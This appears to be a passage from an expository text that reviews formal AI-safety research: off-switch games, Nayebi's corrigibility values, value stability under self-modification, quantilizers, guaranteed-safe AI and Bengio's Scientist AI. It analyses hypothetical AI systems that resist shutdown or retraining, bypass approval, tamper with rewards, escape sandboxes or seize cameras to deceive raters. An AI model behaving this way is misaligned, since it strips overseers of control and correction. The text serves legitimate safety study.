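The assistant leaves the switch working because doing so serves the manager's goals, which are the only goals it has. This is a simple *assistance game*, in which the machine treats everything the person does, including reaching for the switch, as evidence about what she wants.

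If the manager decides wrongly with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, deferring is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. This is less than 7, the value of acting, once e exceeds 2/11, about 18%. If she errs only by stopping good orders, the threshold is 2/9, about 22%. If she errs only by approving bad ones, deferring is never worse than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reports that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever pattern the human's errors follow.

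The assistant also has less reason to defer as it learns and becomes more certain, yet people most need the off switch when a system is confident and wrong. If the assistant becomes 99% sure that the order is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a manager with error rate e is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will bypass a manager who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

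Critics including Carey (2018) and Neth (2025) doubt that uncertainty about what people value is enough to make an AI assistant accept correction. The assistant defers only if its beliefs allow for the mistake it is making, and a programmer may have left that possibility out. Soares and colleagues had already described such a system, which aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would try to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. An off switch also has no value to a system that believes a person's decision will teach it nothing, perhaps because it thinks she is confused.

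Even a perfectly rational manager may not be enough if she and the assistant know different things. Suppose the assistant knows which of two suppliers has stock, while the manager knows which of two experiments she will run. They can't tell each other, and all four combinations are equally likely. The order is worth:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Supplier 2 | −10 | +10 |

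If the assistant always waits for approval, the manager has to decide without knowing the supplier. An order is then worth 0 on average for experiment A and 4.5 for experiment B, so she approves it for B, and the overall average is 2.25. But the assistant could order from Supplier 1 without asking and wait for approval only with Supplier 2. The manager would then know that a request always means Supplier 2 and would approve it only for experiment B, which would raise the overall average to 4.75. An assistant that cares only about her interests therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that private information can have this effect. Communication solves the problem in this example, because always waiting would be worth 5 if the assistant could name the supplier.

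### Nayebi's five values

The alternative is to make a system value deference directly, whether or not it expects to learn anything. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes this approach, starting with an impossibility result. The result concerns an agent that maximises a single stream of reward in a world where shutdown ends all reward, the agent can tamper with its reward and fix it at more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward. The agent will resist shutdown and tamper with its reward, and in some of these worlds it will seek out the catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every world of this kind. This conclusion depends heavily on the premises, which make shutdown worthless to the agent and tampering highly rewarding.

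His own design scores the assistant on five things:

- *Deference* (U₁): +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
- *Switch access* (U₂): a penalty for any expected change in whether the off switch works.
- *Truthfulness* (U₃): +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
- *Caution* (U₄): a penalty of up to 1 for expected changes to what an agent could still achieve on a range of other goals, as a sign of irreversible effects.
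- *Task* (U₅): ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough to give a strict order of priority. If B is 1 and any caution penalty is 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An assistant that waits but lies, causes the greatest side effects and fails at its task scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher. Smaller caution penalties require larger gaps. If the smallest possible penalty is 0.01, α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅.

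The single-round theorem states that, with such weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then tries to do its task well. For any policy that breaks one of these rules, the proof constructs a higher-scoring policy that follows that rule. The step about side effects assumes that some truthful message always reduces the penalty to zero, which may be false if the approved action has side effects.

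Unlike the off-switch game, this works whatever the two parties know and however often the human is wrong. The drawback is that the assistant would wait for the manager to approve the large order even if she got half her decisions wrong, and the expected value would then be 3.5 instead of 7.

The design avoids Nayebi's impossibility result because the agent earns points for deferring and because the scores are fixed rules, so no action in the model can tamper with them. Having several scores is not the reason, since their weighted total is still a single number.

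Nayebi also shows that a corrigible system need not be beneficial. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly obedient system takes the action and produces an outcome worth −2. To guarantee a benefit, he borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must stop the system whenever she should expect shutdown to be better, and shutdown must be worth at least zero on average.

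### Errors and many rounds

Real systems learn their values imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total score, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the system's plan falls short of the best one. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the margins by which waiting, honesty and caution are sure to win. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes side effects is at most

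(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.001, the bound is about 1.2%, which would be a useful guarantee.

Over many rounds, rewarding obedience can give the assistant a reason to disobey. Suppose it earns about 11 points each day that it waits for approval and tells the truth, and nothing after it is shut down. If it acts without approval today, it loses 14 points. But if doing so prevents a shutdown and gains it two more days of obedient service, it has a net gain of about 8 points.

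Nayebi's multi-step theorem excludes such cases by requiring each margin to be larger than the most that future rounds could be worth. Let γ be the discount factor, the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Nayebi says suitable weights exist if γ is below a threshold of at most 1/3, but his conditions require γ to be below 1/9. The margin for caution is at most α₄, while the future can be worth more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), because each of the first four weights is at least α₄ and the proof allows for a change from the lowest score to the highest. An assistant that worked in daily rounds would value tomorrow at less than a ninth of today, and the day after at less than an eighty-first. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Thornley found between patience and accepting shutdown.

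For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, or capping their size. But if each round's reward must lie between −K and K, one round's choice can gain at most 2K, while the proof allows for future losses of up to 2Kγ/(1 − γ). So with a uniform cap, the proof still needs γ below 1/2.

When the conditions hold, the probability of any failure in T rounds is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

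where C is large if the margins only just exceed what the future could offer. With no errors, the bound is zero, and the assistant never fails. With errors, it grows extremely fast. For γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the last factor is about 539 billion, so to keep the bound below 1%, the errors would have to be more than 50 trillion times smaller than the margins. The assistant might still behave well, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

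Two other multi-step guarantees are weak. The first is an upper bound of 99.6% on the chance that a meter of lost control, which runs from 0 to 1, passes 0.9 within 100 rounds. The second is a guarantee of net benefit to people, which holds only if every safe round achieves the highest possible task value and there are no errors. The condition about successors holds by design, because every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five values.

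The most important assumption is that the learned total is accurate for *every* possible history. The paper's abstract describes learning each component to a small mean-squared error, but that is only an average. Training can't normally establish accuracy for every history, and a single large error, like the one in the railway's value function at the crash, would violate the assumption. The theorems also assume that the trained system very nearly maximises the score, which the CoinRun agent didn't do. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate the components, such as checking statements against retrieved documents for truthfulness, but these are proxies. He describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. Every trained system faces that task, but it is also much of what makes alignment hard.

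### After someone has tampered with the system

An attacker might overwrite the five values, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the same wrapping argument as the nerve-gas example, so the result has the same limits as Rice's theorem. The result also doesn't make an unaltered agent less safe.

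He also claims that a randomised test can quickly decide whether an agent is safe over a limited number of steps, even while protecting private data. Safety here means that the probability of a violation is zero. But the test in his proof runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so it would usually pass an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs.

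### Choosing which assumption to drop

Nobody has proved that a value function can't be both useful and corrigible, and Nayebi has proved that one can be both in the single-round model. The question is still open for a patient agent that acts many times. The negative theorems about such agents have helped designers because their assumptions are stated exactly. Thornley used his theorems to identify Completeness as the assumption to drop. In the off-switch game, the machine is no longer assumed to know what it should value, and Nayebi drops the assumption that it places no value on shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for uncertainty, preferential gaps, and values ranked so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for the loss of a higher one.

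*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) drops Soares and colleagues' third condition and gives the system the goal of shutting itself down. The shutdown button is outside an inner sandbox, which is inside a stronger outer one. Once the system can escape the inner sandbox, it does so and presses the button, which warns its developers. A proof that this is safe would have to assume that the system becomes able to escape the inner sandbox before it becomes dangerous, that its abilities don't jump past that point all at once, and that it has the intended goal. The developers would also have to heed the warning, and they might ignore it.

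## Whether safe values would stay in place

Some critics think that a general AI system's values must eventually become unsafe, even if they start out safe, because the system will learn, rewrite itself and replace its own parts.

### Why a system might keep its values

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores points for winning. It finds a bug that would let it swap its goal for one that gives full marks to every situation. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it judges the future:

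| Type of agent | Goal it judges by | Behaviour it expects afterwards | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | Makes the swap |
| Ignorant | The present one | The same as before | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | The present one | That of an agent with the new goal | Refuses |

The realistic agent refuses to change its goal because a version of itself whose goal was met by any position would play bad chess, which scores poorly by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts by choosing optimally, it will make only changes to itself that leave its actions just as good by its original goal. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that rewrites itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

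This is good news for safe values, but the theorem assumes that the agent never chooses badly and knows what each rewrite would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. It doesn't cover ordinary learning, such as the laboratory's monthly retraining of its assistant, because an agent that adjusts its behaviour by a fixed learning rule counts as unmodified throughout.

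### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect choice. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 each day and values each day at γ times the day before. It may take any action whose value is within ε of the best. By day t, its remaining future can be worth less than it should be by as much as

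min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.9, a perfect future is worth 10. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.01. A rewrite that makes the agent worthless to anyone relying on it from the 67th day onwards reduces that value by 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, by the agent's estimate today. This is within the tolerance, so the agent may go ahead.

Heavier discounting makes this worse. Nayebi's multi-step guarantee of corrigibility needed a discount factor γ below 1/9. His design is different, but in this model an agent with γ = 1/10 and the same tolerance could be worthless by the fourth day.

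Errors in what the agent knows do less damage than errors in how it chooses. If the agent chooses perfectly but its values are wrong by up to 0.01 a day, the loss with γ at 0.9 never exceeds 0.2, however long it runs. This is because the agent makes no change that it rates as bad, and the values it uses to rate changes are almost correct.

All these figures are worst cases. The model allows the agent to rewrite itself in any way, with nobody to correct it, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. A real system's mistakes would probably vary in size and direction, and few would be the most harmful that the tolerance allows.

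### The Löbian obstacle

A system could guard against bad rewrites by demanding proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "Gödel machine", which changes its code only after proving that the change is useful by its present goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, also want something like proof, because risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling the values, the chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites does so is about 63%. Proofs carry no such separate risk as long as their axioms are true. (Endless rewriting doesn't make failure certain, though. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with every rewrite, the total never reaches 0.2%.)

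But a system that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor. Suppose the laboratory assistant does only what a proof system T proves safe, and it wants to build a faster assistant that follows the same rule. It can't predict what the faster assistant will do, but it can prove that T will have proved each action safe. To approve the design, it also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe. The assistant itself reasons in T, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that a consistent system can't vouch for all its own proofs. If T did, it could prove anything, including that ordering nerve gas is safe:

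1. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then ordering nerve gas is safe." Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose T proves S. T can then also prove that it has proved S, and by combining the two it proves that ordering nerve gas is safe.
3. Since T vouches for its own proofs, ordering nerve gas is then safe.
4. So if T proves S, ordering nerve gas is safe. That is exactly what S states, and T can go through this argument itself, so T proves S.
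5. By step 2, T proves that ordering nerve gas is safe.

The assistant could check every possible action of its faster successor in advance, but then it would have little need to build the successor. It could instead reason in a stronger system in which it can prove that T is reliable. But each successor would then have to use a weaker system than its predecessor's, so an assistant that started with ten levels of trust would have none left after ten successors.

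This *Löbian obstacle* doesn't make the faster assistant unsafe, because an assistant that requires a proof and can't find one stays as it is. That limits its progress but preserves its values. The risk comes from systems that change themselves without a proof.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle for some agents that reason by logic, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve changes to itself. Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this and sketch proofs that certain expected-value maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

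Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. If an agent chooses its whole policy at once, the proof takes only a few lines. Any policy that includes self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so it can't be worth more in a world where rewards depend only on behaviour. But this agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self.

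An agent that chooses one action at a time may fail to cooperate with its later self. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it will press green the other time, it does better to press red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such situations don't arise. The theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues expect even their planned improvements to be "woefully unrealistic".

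One critic of the 2013 paper saw no more reason to think it was relevant to real AI than a model based on the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that work on a difficult question has to start somewhere, and that even a formal model that doesn't fit real AI lets people state exactly what it can't do. When he announced the paper, he had argued that anyone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has no hope of building a real chess program. This is a fair defence of the research, but the critic's doubt still applies when the obstacle is used to argue for impossibility, because today's neural networks don't choose their actions by proving them safe.

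### Selection among a system's parts

Forrest Landry makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on how a system reasons. He claims that artificial parts will come to produce surroundings that suit their own material, whatever goals the system has. Remmelt Ellen, who has presented the argument to AI safety researchers, calls this process *substrate-needs convergence*.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
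| 1. General AI will be machinery that learns, and that maintains and replaces its parts without people | Conceptual: Ellen defines general AI this way |
| 2. Parts wear out, and new hardware and code vary | Empirical, and hard to deny |
| 3. Parts whose effects help them to last and to be copied become more common | Conceptual, provided that copies inherit the differences |
| 4. The surroundings that suit artificial parts are deadly to people | Empirical, and doubtful |
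| 5. The system can't detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the trend | Partly empirical, and the main point in dispute in the comments |

The conclusion is that the machinery will, given enough time, make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years, because code spreads quickly and new variants can reuse existing functions. Ellen compares these variants to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats, even though rats are much cleverer than it is. Cats then eat the rats and become the parasite's next hosts.

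On premise 4, Ellen points out that hardware can tolerate a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can. But this doesn't mean hardware needs heat, and computer chips work better when cool. Making chips requires furnaces and poisonous chemicals, but it doesn't require the whole planet to be hot. Oxygen and damp do corrode electronics, however, so some push toward conditions that harm humans is plausible.

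### Whether correction can keep up

One commenter replied that a sufficiently intelligent aligned system would notice this danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI. The commenter added that the system could design a successor with error-correcting codes so good that the successor's copies would almost never go wrong. Ellen answered that this credits error correction with magical powers, and that those who trust it bear the burden of proof.

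The commenter is right about plain copying. Suppose a description of the system's values is a billion bits long, and each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day. The system keeps seven copies and restores every bit by majority vote once a day. A bit is lost only if at least four of its seven copies flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. The chance of losing any of the billion bits in a million years is then about 1 in 80,000.

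Ellen's main objection concerns errors that are harder to define than a flipped bit. Checksums catch damaged messages but not viruses, and a virus scanner won't find a hidden flaw in a neural network. He adds that it takes many pieces of code to track the side effects of one piece, so the system can never track all of its own side effects.

But inspection doesn't have to catch everything. Suppose a rare harmful variant would multiply by 1.05 in each generation, and inspection removes a fraction c of its copies. The variant spreads only if 1.05 × (1 − c) is greater than 1, so removing 5% of the copies in each generation is enough to make it dwindle. Ellen rightly says that inspection favours whatever escapes it, and it fails against a variant it never detects. If such a variant starts as a billionth of the population and has the same advantage, it will be in the majority after about 425 generations.

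Premise 5 therefore holds only if some variants thrive, endanger people and go unnoticed until it is too late. A planet becoming deadly to people is much easier to notice than the component responsible. The system could monitor the air, the water and especially the people, and stop production if they fell ill. This would not help if the damage was already irreversible by then, which is possible, but Landry's premises don't establish that it would be.

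The system could also reduce the inherited variation that selection acts on. If a factory makes every chip from a checked master design, a fault that gives one chip an advantage isn't passed on to later chips. A learning system can't freeze all its code in this way, but it could freeze the designs of its factories and inspect the rest.

Such precautions use resources, and a rival system that used none to protect people might grow faster. The commenter had in mind one dominant system. Landry's argument is much stronger if many systems compete and nobody can inspect them all.

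### Moves that nobody can foresee

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues from complexity instead of selection, treating any general agent as a complex adaptive system whose behaviour emerges from its interactions with an equally complex world. Nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet, and its "factory settings" for good behaviour may wear away as it learns. Even a robot waiter, he argues, would need autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, and the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that complete alignment is impossible even in principle.

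He doesn't conclude that all alignment is impossible. He recommends aiming for *bounded alignment*, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. His method is to teach values in stages while an agent's abilities grow, as parents do with children, instead of training a very capable model first and teaching it values afterwards. The method is worth trying, but the standard is too lax for a powerful system, because an agent that behaves acceptably on every day but one could cause a catastrophe on that day.

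People may be able to predict whether a general agent will be safe even though, as Minai rightly says, they won't be able to predict its behaviour in detail. An amateur playing a top chess engine can't foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But she can be almost certain that she will lose, because the engine picks each move for its chances of winning.

This comparison is reassuring only about the result the chess engine aims for. Nobody can predict whether it will finish the game with its queen, because it will give up the queen whenever that helps it win. If safety is part of what an AI system aims for, people can expect its surprising actions to be safe, within the limits of its competence. But any surprising action could be unsafe if the system will give up safety whenever that helps it reach its goal, as the engine does with its queen. The engine also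 keeps the same goal throughout the game, whereas Minai's agent may not.

### How long the values have to last

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its successor, but it doesn't limit what the successor will value. Landry's argument is incomplete at premise 5, because side effects that nobody can track don't necessarily add up to extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an impossibility proof might have to show that no AI can keep its total risk of failure low over many rewrites, and none of these arguments shows that.

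The premises also fit only some of the systems people could build. Landry's argument would not apply to a general AI system while it relied on human-run factories for its parts. That might not be long, since companies have an incentive to automate the factories.

Only Landry's argument is meant to cover every possible value function, and it has at least one exception. A system that valued working for fifty years and then shutting down for good, without ever replacing its parts, would leave nothing for selection to act on. After it shut down, people would decide whether to build another.

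The arguments are weaker still if the values don't have to last forever. The laboratory only needs its assistant's values to last from one audit to the next, provided that it keeps a clean copy to restore, the audits are good enough to detect a change, and no disaster happens in between. The assistant also has to accept the repair, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist changes to its goal even when the goal is wrong. If the assistant's values have already drifted, it will have a reason to refuse the clean copy.

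## Approaches that come with proofs

A laboratory would want a guarantee before switching on an assistant that might one day refuse a clean copy. Assistance games and Nayebi's corrigible agents come with guarantees about accepting correction. Other researchers want to guarantee that a system will seldom do serious harm, even if its values are somewhat wrong. Most of their proofs are short and correct, but the premises are the difficult part.

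### Quantilizers

A system that always takes the action it values most can be ruined by a single overrated disaster. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. The paper it announces, by Jessica Taylor, proposes a *quantilizer* instead, which works like this:

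1. Start with a baseline that gives each action a probability, for example how often people take it.
2. Rank the actions by the value function.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the baseline and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the baseline.

Suppose the laboratory's staff place 1,000 different orders equally often, and q is 0.01. The assistant picks one of the ten best orders at random, so each of these has a chance of 1/10 instead of 1/1,000. No action can become more than 1/q (here 100) times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If an ordinary order has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. The proof doesn't depend on the value function, which could be as wrong as the one that rated a train crash at 1.

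Taylor also proved that if a designer refuses to make any action more than t times as likely as in the baseline, quantilizing with q = 1/t gives the highest expected score, as *when to use quantilization* explains. Setting q to 1 gives pure imitation. As q approaches zero, the system becomes a maximiser and the guarantee disappears.

Repeated use weakens the bound. Over 10,000 orders, an independent risk of one in ten thousand per order adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% if the staff placed the orders. The bound weakens further for harms that take several orders. If bleach and ammonia each appear in one order in 1,000, the chance that two given orders are for bleach and then ammonia is one in a million. Quantilizing each order separately can raise that to one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as likely. In general, a harm that takes n orders can become (1/q)ⁿ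 times as likely. The assistant could instead quantilize once, over plans for the whole year. This keeps the factor at 100, but if the orders are largely independent, the best 1% of yearly plans will be only slightly better than an ordinary year.

The bound is also only as good as the baseline. If the staff order something dangerous once in 200 orders, the bound allows a 50% chance that the system will do so. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version in which the baseline gives every outcome the same probability. The guarantee then compares the system with something that acts at random, which offers little reassurance in a chemical store. The bound can also allow harmful omissions. If 99% of ordinary orders don't include a battery for the smoke alarm, it permits an assistant that never orders one.

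The most serious limit on quantilizers is their usefulness. If only one in a billion ordinary proposals for a new drug would work, q has to be about one in a billion to find one reliably. The bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and fairly safely, which don't require a superintelligence.

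### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must hold, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

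Suppose the laboratory may never hold more than 50 litres of a flammable solvent. In the world model, solvent arrives only through the assistant's orders, and the staff might use none of it. The assistant may place an order only if the stock, pending deliveries and the new order total at most 50 litres. The verifier can then prove that the laboratory never exceeds the limit, because the total starts below 50 litres and no permitted order takes it above 50. The proof covers every sequence of orders, whatever the assistant values.

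Then a visiting chemist arrives with 20 litres in the boot of her car. If the store already holds 45 litres, the laboratory now has 65. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a laboratory where this can't happen.

Critics object that the world model and the specification are the whole difficulty. A limit in litres is easy to write down, but specifying "cause no catastrophe" is roughly the problem that people wanted to solve. The framework partly addresses this objection. The model only needs enough detail for the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the dangers, as the solvent model does by assuming that nobody uses any solvent. The verifier can also work with a set of models, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on any one model being right.

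This answer is good for narrow tasks but weaker for a general system, which can talk to people, so a model of its effects has to include how they respond. If the risk of disaster is one in a million under the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the laboratory can't claim a risk much below 1%, however good the proof is.

Some of the parts are further along than others. The Linux checker for eBPF programs already does something similar routinely, but it models a processor instead of the world and checks rules about memory instead of human safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research goals and describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to build. It also proposes turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check.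 This has limits, since a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket but can't write down how she recognises her mother. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ significantly from how the best models are normally trained.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain data and uses them to assign probabilities to answers, without acting to make any answer come true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe.

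Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, including people who lie or want power. To avoid this, Scientist AI treats most text as a record that somebody said something. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company declares its product safe, the data establish only that the company said so, not that the product is safe. Training then moves the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it. A guardrail outside the predictor withholds any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

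The convergence results show that, with enough computation, the predictor will almost never be confident where the posterior isn't. For example, it will almost never put a risk below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%. This proves less than one might hope, because the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will meet, which already makes large errors rare, including confident ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also accept that the posterior may be wrong, since the data may not contain enough information about a hazard.

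Their main safety theorem concerns what happens before training has converged. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random numbers, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

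If, in each band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the risk is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the result depends entirely on C and R.

Yao claimed that safe policies are so rare that training will never find one. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dangerous predictors, claiming that training will almost never find one. Their version is much more careful because they use C to account explicitly for how far training differs from a random draw. But in practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly.

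They give an example to show why R should be small. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge perhaps 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users before the chatbot did severe harm on that scale. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned this, R would be at least about one in 1,000, however many users there were.

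The argument for a small C is that training does not reward causing harm and so does not select for harmful predictors. That removes one important route to danger, but others remain. Training did not reward the CoinRun agent for ignoring coins either, but running to the right happened to coincide with a high score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that accidental correlations like this could raise C but argue that they should be weak.

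The argument for the guardrail also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor behind it would be safe over its whole period of use. The assumption is necessary because small increases in risk can add up. If the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.01, a thousand answers could together raise them by almost 10. That would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk.

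### Whether prediction can stay free of goals

An honest prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the laboratory asks whether its main supplier will go bankrupt, and the supplier's other customers will see the answer. If the predictor gives a probability of 90%, those customers leave and the supplier probably fails. If it gives 10%, they stay and the supplier probably survives. Either prediction would be accurate once published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. In Bengio and colleagues' design, code outside the predictor makes this choice using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with less risk of harm. That is a sensible place to make the choice, but it gives the whole system a goal even if the predictor doesn't have one.

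They also try to define what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images and the data support both equally, the predictor must treat them alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. A predictor that meets the definition can't steer the number to 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image, so the definition excludes many hidden goals but not all.

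A system that only predicts could be very useful for forecasting, suggesting hypotheses and judging whether another system's plans are dangerous. But anyone can ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to make them rich and then carry out that plan, and the person and the predictor together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse from their guarantees, along with questions designed to mislead the predictor.

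Much of the design is still a list of requirements, and the paper gives no finished algorithm for turning raw text into records of who said what. It does suggest an experiment in which researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, although finding none wouldn't prove it.

### Looking for a story of failure

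Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group. In *My research methodology* he describes a method that resembles the search for a proof. Researchers propose an algorithm for training a safe system, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If they find one, they drop or repair the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely.

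A system could predict what cameras will show after each possible plan and pick the plan whose video people like best. This could fail if the system came to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos. It could then find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows a pleasant fiction, which the raters would score higher than video of any real future.

Sometimes the story itself turns out to be inconsistent. Christiano imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms and so never forms the concepts people would need to understand it. But a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. This objection doesn't rule out a less extreme version, in which the system thinks in terms that are alien to people.

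The method suits an unsettled question because either outcome would be informative. An algorithm that survives years of attempts to break it would be a good candidate, although Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. If every algorithm fails, the stories of how they fail might combine into a general account of why alignment is impossible. The method's main weakness is its reliance on the word "plausible", which he admits is imprecise.

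### Estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe

The plan that ARC now follows, as one of its researchers describes it, has four steps:

1. Watch a network during training and record each piece of structure that it acquires.
2. Use the record to estimate how the network will behave, without relying on test runs.
3. Estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the network until that estimate is acceptably low.

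Ordinary testing can't do the third step for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ test runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The second method relies on knowing that the conditions are independent, which somebody has to learn from the network's structure.

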